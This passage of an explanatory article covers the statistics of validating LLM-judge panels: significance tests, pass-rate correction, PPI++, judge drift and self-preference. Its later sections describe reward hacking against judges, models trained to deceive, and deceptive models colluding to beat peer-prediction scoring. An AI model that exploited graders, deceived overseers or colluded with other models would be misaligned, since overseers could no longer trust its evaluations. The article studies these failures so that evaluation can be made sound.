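| Panel right | 375 | 35 |
| Panel wrong | 25 | 65 |

The panel is right 82% of the time and the judge 80%. McNemar's test ignores the 440 items on which both are right or both are wrong, because they contain no information about which is better. If the two were equally good, the other 60 items would split like coin tosses. With $b$ items that only the panel got right and $c$ that only the judge got right, the version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is

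$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|35-25|-1)^2}{60} = 1.35$$

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. Two equally good graders would differ by at least the observed amount about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for the panel's advantage runs from −1 to 5 points, so the two-point gain could easily be noise.

The same gain would be significant if the panel and the judge differed less often. If only the panel were right on 12 items and only the judge on 2, the exact probability of so uneven a split would be about 1%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting:

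$$2.80\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}$$

Here $D$ is the share of items on which exactly one of the two is right. In the example $D$ is 12%, so a test on 500 labeled items can reliably detect only gains of at least 4.3 points. Detecting a two-point gain would take about 2,350 labeled items.

An unpaired test would need even more items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many items. Kotawala also warns against taking the sample size from an unpaired calculator and multiplying it by one minus the correlation. With three common formulas or programs, this gives 515 items for an example that needs 1,028.

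Two of the panel leads reported earlier could be due to chance. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* beat its best member on MNLI by two items in 1,000. Even if those were the only items on which just one of them was right, a split that uneven would occur by chance 50% of the time. The best panel that Laddha and colleagues tested led Phi-4 by about 39 verdicts out of 64,824. That lead would be significant only if there were fewer than about 380 items (0.6%) on which just one of the two was right.

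The test assumes that items are independent. Kotawala found that a benchmark was too small to reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in a top-ten ranking. The number rose to six when Kotawala allowed for questions on the same subject being related. A builder with several items from each source should resample whole sources when calculating the interval.

Testing many panels also produces false winners. Yang and colleagues ran 18 paired tests of whether a newer or larger judge beat the one before it. They used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the 18 p-values to be below 0.05/18, the next below 0.05/17, and so on. Only two tests passed, both comparing the smallest Qwen3 judge with the next size up. A builder who tests one fixed panel against one fixed judge doesn't need this correction.

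Sometimes the panel is cheaper, and the builder only needs to know that it isn't much worse. The builder should then decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. An interval from −1 to 5 points would satisfy a builder who accepts a loss of up to two points.

### Correcting a pass rate for the panel's mistakes

Many panels exist to estimate what share of a model's outputs is good, and the share they pass is a biased estimate of it. If a share $\theta$ of outputs is good, the panel passes

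$$p = \text{Se}\,\theta + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\theta)$$

where Se and Sp are the panel's own sensitivity and specificity, measured on labelled outputs. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

If a panel with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 30% of outputs, the corrected share of good outputs is (0.3 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 14.3%. Among 1,000 outputs, the panel would pass about 129 of 143 good ones and 171 of 857 bad ones, so more than half of its passes would be mistakes. The correction estimates how many outputs are good, but it doesn't identify which passes are wrong.

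For this panel, the raw rate is too high when fewer than two-thirds of outputs are good and too low when more are. Comparing raw rates therefore understates the gap between a good model and a bad one.

The divisor is Youden's J, so a weak panel magnifies every sampling error. With $n$ unlabelled outputs, $m_1$ labelled good ones and $m_0$ labelled bad ones, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of the corrected share as

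$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0}\right]$$

If a panel passes about half of 1,000 outputs, its pass rate has a standard error of 1.6 points. At a J of 0.1, correcting the pass rate for the panel's errors raises the standard error to 16 points, even if the builder knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. The corrected rate can also fall below 0 or rise above 100%. Software often replaces such a result with 0 or 100%, but the builder should treat it as a sign that the panel's error rates may have changed.

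The builder might estimate the share of good outputs more precisely from the labels alone. Suppose the builder labels 200 outputs at random and the panel grades another 10,000. In the example, the panel's corrected share has a standard error of 4.0 points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the panel's specificity, compared with 2.5 points for the share among the 200 labelled outputs.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the correction beats the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must be above 0.71 when half of the outputs are good, and above 0.86 when 90% are. None of seven judges met the paper's condition on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini did on the easier AlpacaEval.

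### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels to measure the panel's average error directly. The builder calculates how much the panel overstates the pass rate on the labelled outputs, then subtracts that from the panel's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs. If people pass 14% of the labelled outputs and the panel passes 31%, the panel overstates the rate by 17 percentage points. A panel pass rate of 30% on the unlabelled outputs is then corrected to 13%.

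A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how far to trust the panel:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{unlabelled}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share that people passed, and the bracket compares the panel's pass rates on the two sets. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula ignores the panel, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. For the panel in the example the best value is about 0.4, which gives 14 + 0.4 × (30 − 31), or 13.6%. The variance formulas that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out give these standard errors for 200 labels and 10,000 verdicts:

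| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.9 points |
| Labels alone | 2.5 points |
| PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ | 2.1 points |

Only PPI++ gives a better estimate than the labels alone, and the 10,000 verdicts improve it about as much as 78 extra labels would. *No Free Lunch* (2025) offers a rule of thumb that a version of PPI++ helps only if the correlation between verdicts and labels exceeds $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. The threshold is 0.10 with 200 labels and 0.21 with 50, and the panel in the example exceeds both with a correlation of 0.53.

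The older correction, which uses sensitivity and specificity, has one important advantage. Its labelled sample can have a different mix of good and bad outputs from the set being measured. If the builder had labelled equal numbers of each, the panel would pass 55% of that sample, overstating the share of good outputs by only 5 points. Prediction-powered inference would then turn the 30% into 25%, while the older correction would still give 14.3%. PPI++ therefore suits a builder who can label a random sample of the outputs in question, and the older correction suits one who has to reuse labels from elsewhere.

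### When error rates depend on the model under test

Reusing labels assumes that the panel is equally good at grading every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can be badly wrong for a single judge. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

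| Estimate | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction made a wrong answer worse without indicating any uncertainty. PPI++ put the right model ahead, but its interval also missed the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing labels between them, and reporting the difference with an interval. Even a difference near zero doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

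### The Singapore study

Jain and colleagues applied this kind of correction to a whole panel. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback on student programs had passed all 14 of their judges, so no voting rule could have caught it. The four-vote veto still left errors of up to 2.8 points, and the researchers wanted more precise estimates for new models.

They assumed that each model $i$ writes valid feedback at a rate $g_i$, and that each judge $j$ has one sensitivity and one specificity for all models. The judge should then approve a share

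$$P_{ij} = g_i\,\text{Se}_j + (1-g_i)(1-\text{Sp}_j)$$

of the model's feedback. All 14 models wrote feedback and judged everyone's, which gave 196 approval rates for estimating 42 unknowns. The fitting program looked for values that reproduced those rates while staying close to the values known from human labels. It penalised errors in specificity ten times as heavily as errors in sensitivity.

Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because the program could account for high approval rates by treating nearly all the feedback as valid. With labels for one model's feedback, the method matched the best voting rule. With labels for five models' feedback, the largest error fell to 1.2 points.

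The 1.2-point error is less impressive than it sounds. People had labelled feedback from six models, so the researchers fitted the method to five and tested it on the sixth. The 1.2 points is the average error over the six possible tests, while the 2.8 points for the veto is the largest of six errors. Guessing that the sixth model equals the average of the other five would give an average error of 2.3 points, without using any verdicts. But that guess would be 7 points off for GPT-4, whose feedback was unusually poor, so the method is most useful for detecting a model that differs from its predecessors. Jain and colleagues report that with four or more labelled sets, even their method's worst case beat the best voting rule.

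The bias model also takes a lot of labelling. Five sets contain about 5,000 pieces of feedback, and AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the team's own summary, puts the work at about 200 person-hours. Labelling roughly 290 random pieces of a new model's feedback would give the same average error, 1.2 points. The bias model therefore saves labour only if the builder reuses it for at least about 17 new models and the judges' error rates stay the same for all of them.

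### How a validated panel goes stale

A test result applies to the judges, prompts and items tested. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model caused more disagreement between judging set-ups than any other design choice, so replacing a model is the most obvious reason to test again.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced judges of research proposals with newer versions from the same family. When they moved from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading only the comments would not have noticed a problem. With Qwen and Gemma, 37% and 39% of the top group changed. Some of this turnover is noise, since running the same version twice also changes the selection.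 Beyond that noise, the new version added 12 points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Providers can also force a change to the panel. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score student essays. All five version changes shifted the average score, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000, and one judge became unavailable during the study. Recalibrating against human-scored essays removed almost all of the 133-point shift, but not the disagreements about individual essays.

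Changing the prompt can have similar effects. Rewording the instructions partly restored the new Mistral judge's range of scores but did not affect the old version. In Sunkavalli's study, paraphrasing the rubric left the order of the judges from strict to lenient largely unchanged in Portuguese, but changed it much more in English.

An unchanged panel can agree less with people when the items it grades change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift" and lists new user behaviour and new policies among its causes. A panel tested on short answers may be poor at grading long ones, and a cut-off chosen when 90% of outputs were good will be wrong when only half are.

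A builder needs one check for changes in the judges and another for changes in the items. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of items with human labels. Because these don't change, a shift in the verdicts on them must come from the judge. Sunkavalli found that 20 fixed essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, while the smallest change needed about 100 essays. Pass-or-fail verdicts contain less information than scores. With 20 items, at least six verdicts would have to flip, all in the same direction, for a paired test to reach the 5% level.

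The fixed set can't show whether new outputs have become harder to grade, so the builder has to label a small random sample of recent outputs from time to time.

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new version of a judge with about 200 calls before using it. If more than half of its scores are identical, or it barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones, the builder shouldn't use it. If its ranking of the items differs from the old version's by more than repeated runs of either version differ, the builder should rescore the old items or keep the old judge. If only the average score has moved, recalibration may be enough. They set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the rule later gave a sensible result when GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4. It indicated recalibration, which reduced disagreement at the pass mark from 33% to 19%.

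When one judge in a panel is replaced, the whole panel needs checking again, because weights fitted to the old judge may not suit the new one, even if the new one is better. Running the new panel on the old labelled items takes model calls but no new labels. But a builder who keeps adjusting the panel after seeing those results is training on the test set and will eventually need a new one.

### What to report

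Yang and colleagues let pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points. But their software had counted any unreadable first reply as a vote for response A and hadn't saved the replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from debate and how much from correcting those default votes.

*LLJ Cards*, a reporting framework by Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, has 45 questions, including whether the developers plan to maintain or retire the judge. For a panel, the most useful details are:

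- the exact version of each judge, the dates of the calls, the prompts and settings, and the treatment of unreadable verdicts
- who labelled the items, how they were sampled, and how many went into building and testing
- the sensitivity and specificity of the panel and of its best member, with intervals
- the number of items that only the panel got right and the number that only the best judge got right
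- the error correlation between members
- whether a pass rate is raw or corrected, and which models' outputs supplied the labels for the correction
- the date of the last check and the changes that would require another

Fiedler adds that when J is low, the writer should make a weaker claim instead of searching for the method that gives the most favourable estimate. For the 500-item test, the writer would report 82% against 80%, with 35 items in the panel's favour and 25 against, without claiming that the panel is better.

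## Grading models that are more capable than the judges

A developer who wants to grade a new frontier model may have only older or cheaper judges. The reference labels are also often worse, because few people can check the answers. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the labels and the new model are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then the labels are wrong in half of the cases where they disagree with the model. A judge that correctly sides with the model in those cases scores lower against the labels, so its verdicts get less weight.

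### Competence on easy items and on hard ones

Weights fitted mostly on easy items can give the deciding vote to the judge that is worse on hard ones. Suppose a panel has two judges and 80% of items are easy. Judge A is right on 95% of the easy items but guesses on the hard ones, while judge B is right 75% of the time on both. A is right 86% of the time overall, so its log-odds weight is 1.82, compared with 1.10 for B, and A decides every verdict. On hard items the panel is therefore right 50% of the time, although B alone would be right 75% of the time. This matters for comparing frontier models, because if two models both get every easy item right, only the hard items can distinguish them.

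A stronger model's mistakes are also harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models as judges of answers from 15 models. When stronger models wrote the answers, the judges passed nearly all the correct ones but had more trouble catching the wrong ones. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which makes an answer easier to reject. Strong models more often made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. A judge's specificity on a weak model's answers is therefore likely to overstate its specificity on a strong model's answers.

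The builder also can't rely on people to say which items are hard for an AI judge. In ratings of summaries, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found only a weak correlation between what was hard for people and what was hard for AI judges, after controlling for summary quality and rater severity. The AI judges had more trouble with consistency, and people with coherence.

A builder can find some shared mistakes without labels. Gorbett and colleagues show two models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims is false. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those 10 they both accept the true claim too. The builder can detect those six without labels, and so knows that the models share errors on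 at least 6% of the pairs.

After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written verdicts. It misses an error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a low count may mean only that the judges are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal activations. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only 64% to 66% on new ones.

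### Why weak judges save at most half of the labels

Combining a few labels with many verdicts, as PPI++ does, has a limit when the judge is no better than the model under test. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, derive it from two quantities. Let $b$ be the share of the model's outputs that are good, and $a$ the share of outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label. If $0.5 \le a \le b$, the correlation $\rho$ between verdicts and labels satisfies

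$$\rho^2 \le \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{1-\rho^2} \le 2$$

The second expression is the largest factor by which the verdicts can reduce the number of labels needed. An estimate that would take 1,000 labels without a judge takes at least 500 with one, however many verdicts the builder collects.

This is because the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose the model is wrong on a share $e$ of items. The most useful judge that the condition allows catches all of these errors but also fails an equal number of good outputs. Half of the outputs it fails are then good, and only labels can show which. This judge's stretching factor is $2(1-e)$. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the factor is 1.8, so about 556 labels with the judge are as useful as 1,000 without it. Now suppose the judge catches half of the errors and fails as many good outputs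 as the errors it catches. It matches the labels just as often, but the factor falls to 1.25 and the builder needs about 800 labels.

The theorem assumes pass-or-fail scores, labels on a random sample, and an estimate that is right on average whatever the judge's error rates are. A builder can save more labels by assuming that error rates measured on other models still apply, but that assumption is especially risky for a new, stronger model. Dorner and colleagues also assume that judging is about as hard as answering, since otherwise comparing $a$ with $b$ is weak evidence of which model is more capable.

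The theorem doesn't depend on where the verdicts come from, so it also applies to a panel's combined verdict. A panel can exceed the limit only if its verdicts match the labels more often than the model's outputs are good. Even then, the gain is gradual. For example, if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model under test, the maximum factor for PPI++ rises from two to four.

The savings were usually smaller in practice. On MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it approached two for some models but never exceeded it. On MMLU, using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities instead of its verdicts saved more labels, but the factor was still below two when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

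Skipping the correction can reverse the ranking of the models. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions with two possible answers, and grades answers by whether they match its own. Model A is right on 85% of the questions and model B on 95%, and both are right wherever the judge is right. The judge then marks a model wrong only where the model is right and the judge is not. That happens on 5% of the questions for A and 15% for B, so A scores 95% and B scores 85%.

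Dorner and colleagues found that sampling separately from different kinds of item rarely raised the factor above two for frontier models. A better way around the limit is to use tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For instance, a judge that can run a program's tests may catch errors in code it could not have written.

### Judges prefer models that make the same mistakes

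The ranking reverses because the judge rewards answers that share its errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce. For questions with $K$ options, their measure is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{K-1}$$

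Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions, and $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities they give to the correct answer. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them if their answers were independent. If they actually agree on 75%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.28. Unlike error correlation, this measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

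Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without giving the judges reference answers. They measured accuracy and similarity using multiple-choice versions of the questions. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

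The pattern went beyond model families. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. These correlations don't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, and a model's multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect guide to its free-text accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard, grouped by accuracy. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes. This held for models from different developers, and question difficulty seemed to explain little of the pattern.

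Later evidence is mixed. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on 62 questions and found an average correlation of 0.90 within one large group, but only 0.12 between the two best performers, a Claude and a Gemini model. Strong models can therefore fail differently, though the sample of questions is small.

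If a judge favours models like itself, its weight should depend on which model it is grading. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, propose weights proportional to

$$q_m^{\,k}\,\exp(-\eta_1 R_m - \eta_2 T_m)$$

where $q_m$ is judge $m$'s competence, $R_m$ is its average dependence on the other judges, and $T_m$ is its dependence on the model under test. The builder chooses $k$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. With $\eta_2 = 2$, for example, a judge whose $T_m$ is 0.5 higher than that of an otherwise identical judge gets 37% as much weight.

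Kuai and colleagues measure dependence by how often two models fail together, counting a failure more heavily when most other models get the question right. Across 18 models, judges that were more dependent on a model tended to pass too many of its wrong answers, with a correlation of about 0.5. Weighted verdicts were 3.5 points more accurate than a majority vote, though some of that gain may come from the weights' competence term, which a majority vote lacks. The measurements require questions with known answers, so they may not carry over to harder tasks.

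### Telling self-preference from good judgment

A judge that prefers its own answer may be biased or may be right. In the medical tests of *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but its answers also came first in 69.3% of all the judges' rankings. In lists of eight answers, judges ranked their own an average of 1.22 positions higher than the seven other judges ranked them. The difference ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

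Even with a panel of eight judges, models' verdicts on themselves affected the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth when all eight judges counted, but would fall to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, if each model's own verdicts were left out of its average.

The seven outside judges aren't a neutral standard, though. If GPT-5.6 Sol knows something about medicine that the others don't, a higher rank for its answer could be correct. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether the higher rank is correct.

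In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) test another explanation for apparent self-preference, that judges guess on questions they can't answer. They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one, then replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more often. The 33.5% alone would have looked like self-preference. Only about half of the earlier findings they rechecked stayed statistically significant.

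Where judges still preferred their own answers, the more capable ones did not always have a weaker preference. On AlpacaEval, the three smallest Qwen2.5 judges showed no excess preference for their own worse answers, while the excess was 4.9 points for the 7B judge and 11.9 points for the 32B judge. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of responses built to be equally good. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), the more capable models were no less biased and sometimes more so, and scoring several qualities separately reduced the bias by about 31.5% on average.

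### Peer prediction

A model that is too weak to judge an answer may still be able to use it to predict what other models will answer. Peer prediction, a method from economics, turns this into a score. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models as follows:

1. Several models answer the same question.
2. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, the target.
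3. The expert reads another model's answer, the source, and estimates the target's probability again.
4. The source earns the increase in the logarithm of that probability.

The total score of source $s$ over all targets $t$ and experts $j$ is

$$S_s = \sum_t\sum_j \bigl[\ln P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P_j(A_t)\bigr]$$

where $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the two answers. If the source raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, it earns ln 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, it loses 0.69. The method assumes that an informed answer helps predict less informed ones, as someone who has solved a problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

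Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share prior beliefs, no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. This remains approximately true when beliefs differ, provided the group is large and varied enough.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the only expert, SmolLM 135M, was about a sixtieth of Llama's size. Training on verdicts from a 7B judge worked less well. In another test, ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

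The advantage disappears when the judge is stronger. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with whether answers were correct, for answering models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7B expert, peer prediction tended to favour wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert can work out much of the answer alone, so the source adds little. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A builder would need labels to find out whether the method works on a particular task.

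The main objection is that models can collude. The proof covers the case where one model lies and the others are honest, but models that tell the same lie can predict one another's answers. With four participants and a 7B expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. A 360M expert resisted collusion better, though its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

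Shared errors could do the same damage without intent to deceive. If most models hold the same misconception, an answer that repeats it helps predict the other models' answers, much as the label-free formula rated two identical weak judges as perfect. Peer prediction is therefore most promising when models differ in what they know and share few mistakes.

It also requires the expert's probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) describes a related method that doesn't need these probabilities because it only asks a model whether two answers come from the same source.

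### When models learn to please the panel

Panels often choose which outputs to keep or supply the reward for training a model. Both uses make the panel's mistakes more common in the outputs that matter. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a trick that earns top marks from every judge although the answer is bad, and the panel judges everything else perfectly. The panel is right on 99% of ordinary answers. If it picks the best of several answers, however, it picks a bad one whenever at least one contains the trick:

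| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking a bad one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

Three judges with different weaknesses would be much safer than one. Suppose a different trick fools each judge, each trick independently appears in 1% of answers, and an answer has to fool at least two judges to win. The chance of picking a bad answer from 100 is then about 3%, compared with 63.4% for a single judge. If the same trick fools all three judges, the panel is no safer than a single judge.

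Other models can still choose among a model's answers better than the model itself can. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidate solutions, the choices made by a panel of models from other families scored 1.4 to 20 points higher than DeepSeek's own on six of seven benchmarks and tied on the seventh.

Training can make a trick more common as well as selecting for it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

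$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias term instead of the true quality. Averaging several judges doesn't remove a bias they share, so training can still increase it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this pattern in groups of reward models. A group was a better training signal than a single reward model, especially if its members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. But the trained models still learned to exploit errors that the whole group shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since proved that as a group of reward models grows, training converges on what their average score rewards. This removes the hacking if the average is unbiased, but the trained model adopts any bias the members share.

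Whether a model learns to exploit a judge's weakness also depends on how often it produces answers that the judge wrongly accepts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) built a judge that accepted any answer without a boxed final result. One model began exploiting this after 150 training steps, when about 300 such answers had earned a reward. Another model produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. A panel can therefore look safe with one model and fail with another that produces more of the answers the panel misjudges.

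A model trained on labels from a weaker one doesn't always copy the weaker model's mistakes, though. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisors' 79.2%, and the gains were larger when student and supervisor made different mistakes. But those labels were fixed before training. If judges instead score each new answer during training, the student can search for answers they misgrade.

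Keeping one judge out of the training loop can reveal tricks that work only on the panel's members, but not tricks that also fool that judge. The builder therefore also needs fresh labels for outputs that the panel selected or rewarded. In the example with 100 answers to choose from, a random sample of 100 ordinary answers would contain about one successful trick, while a sample of 100 winning answers would contain about 63.
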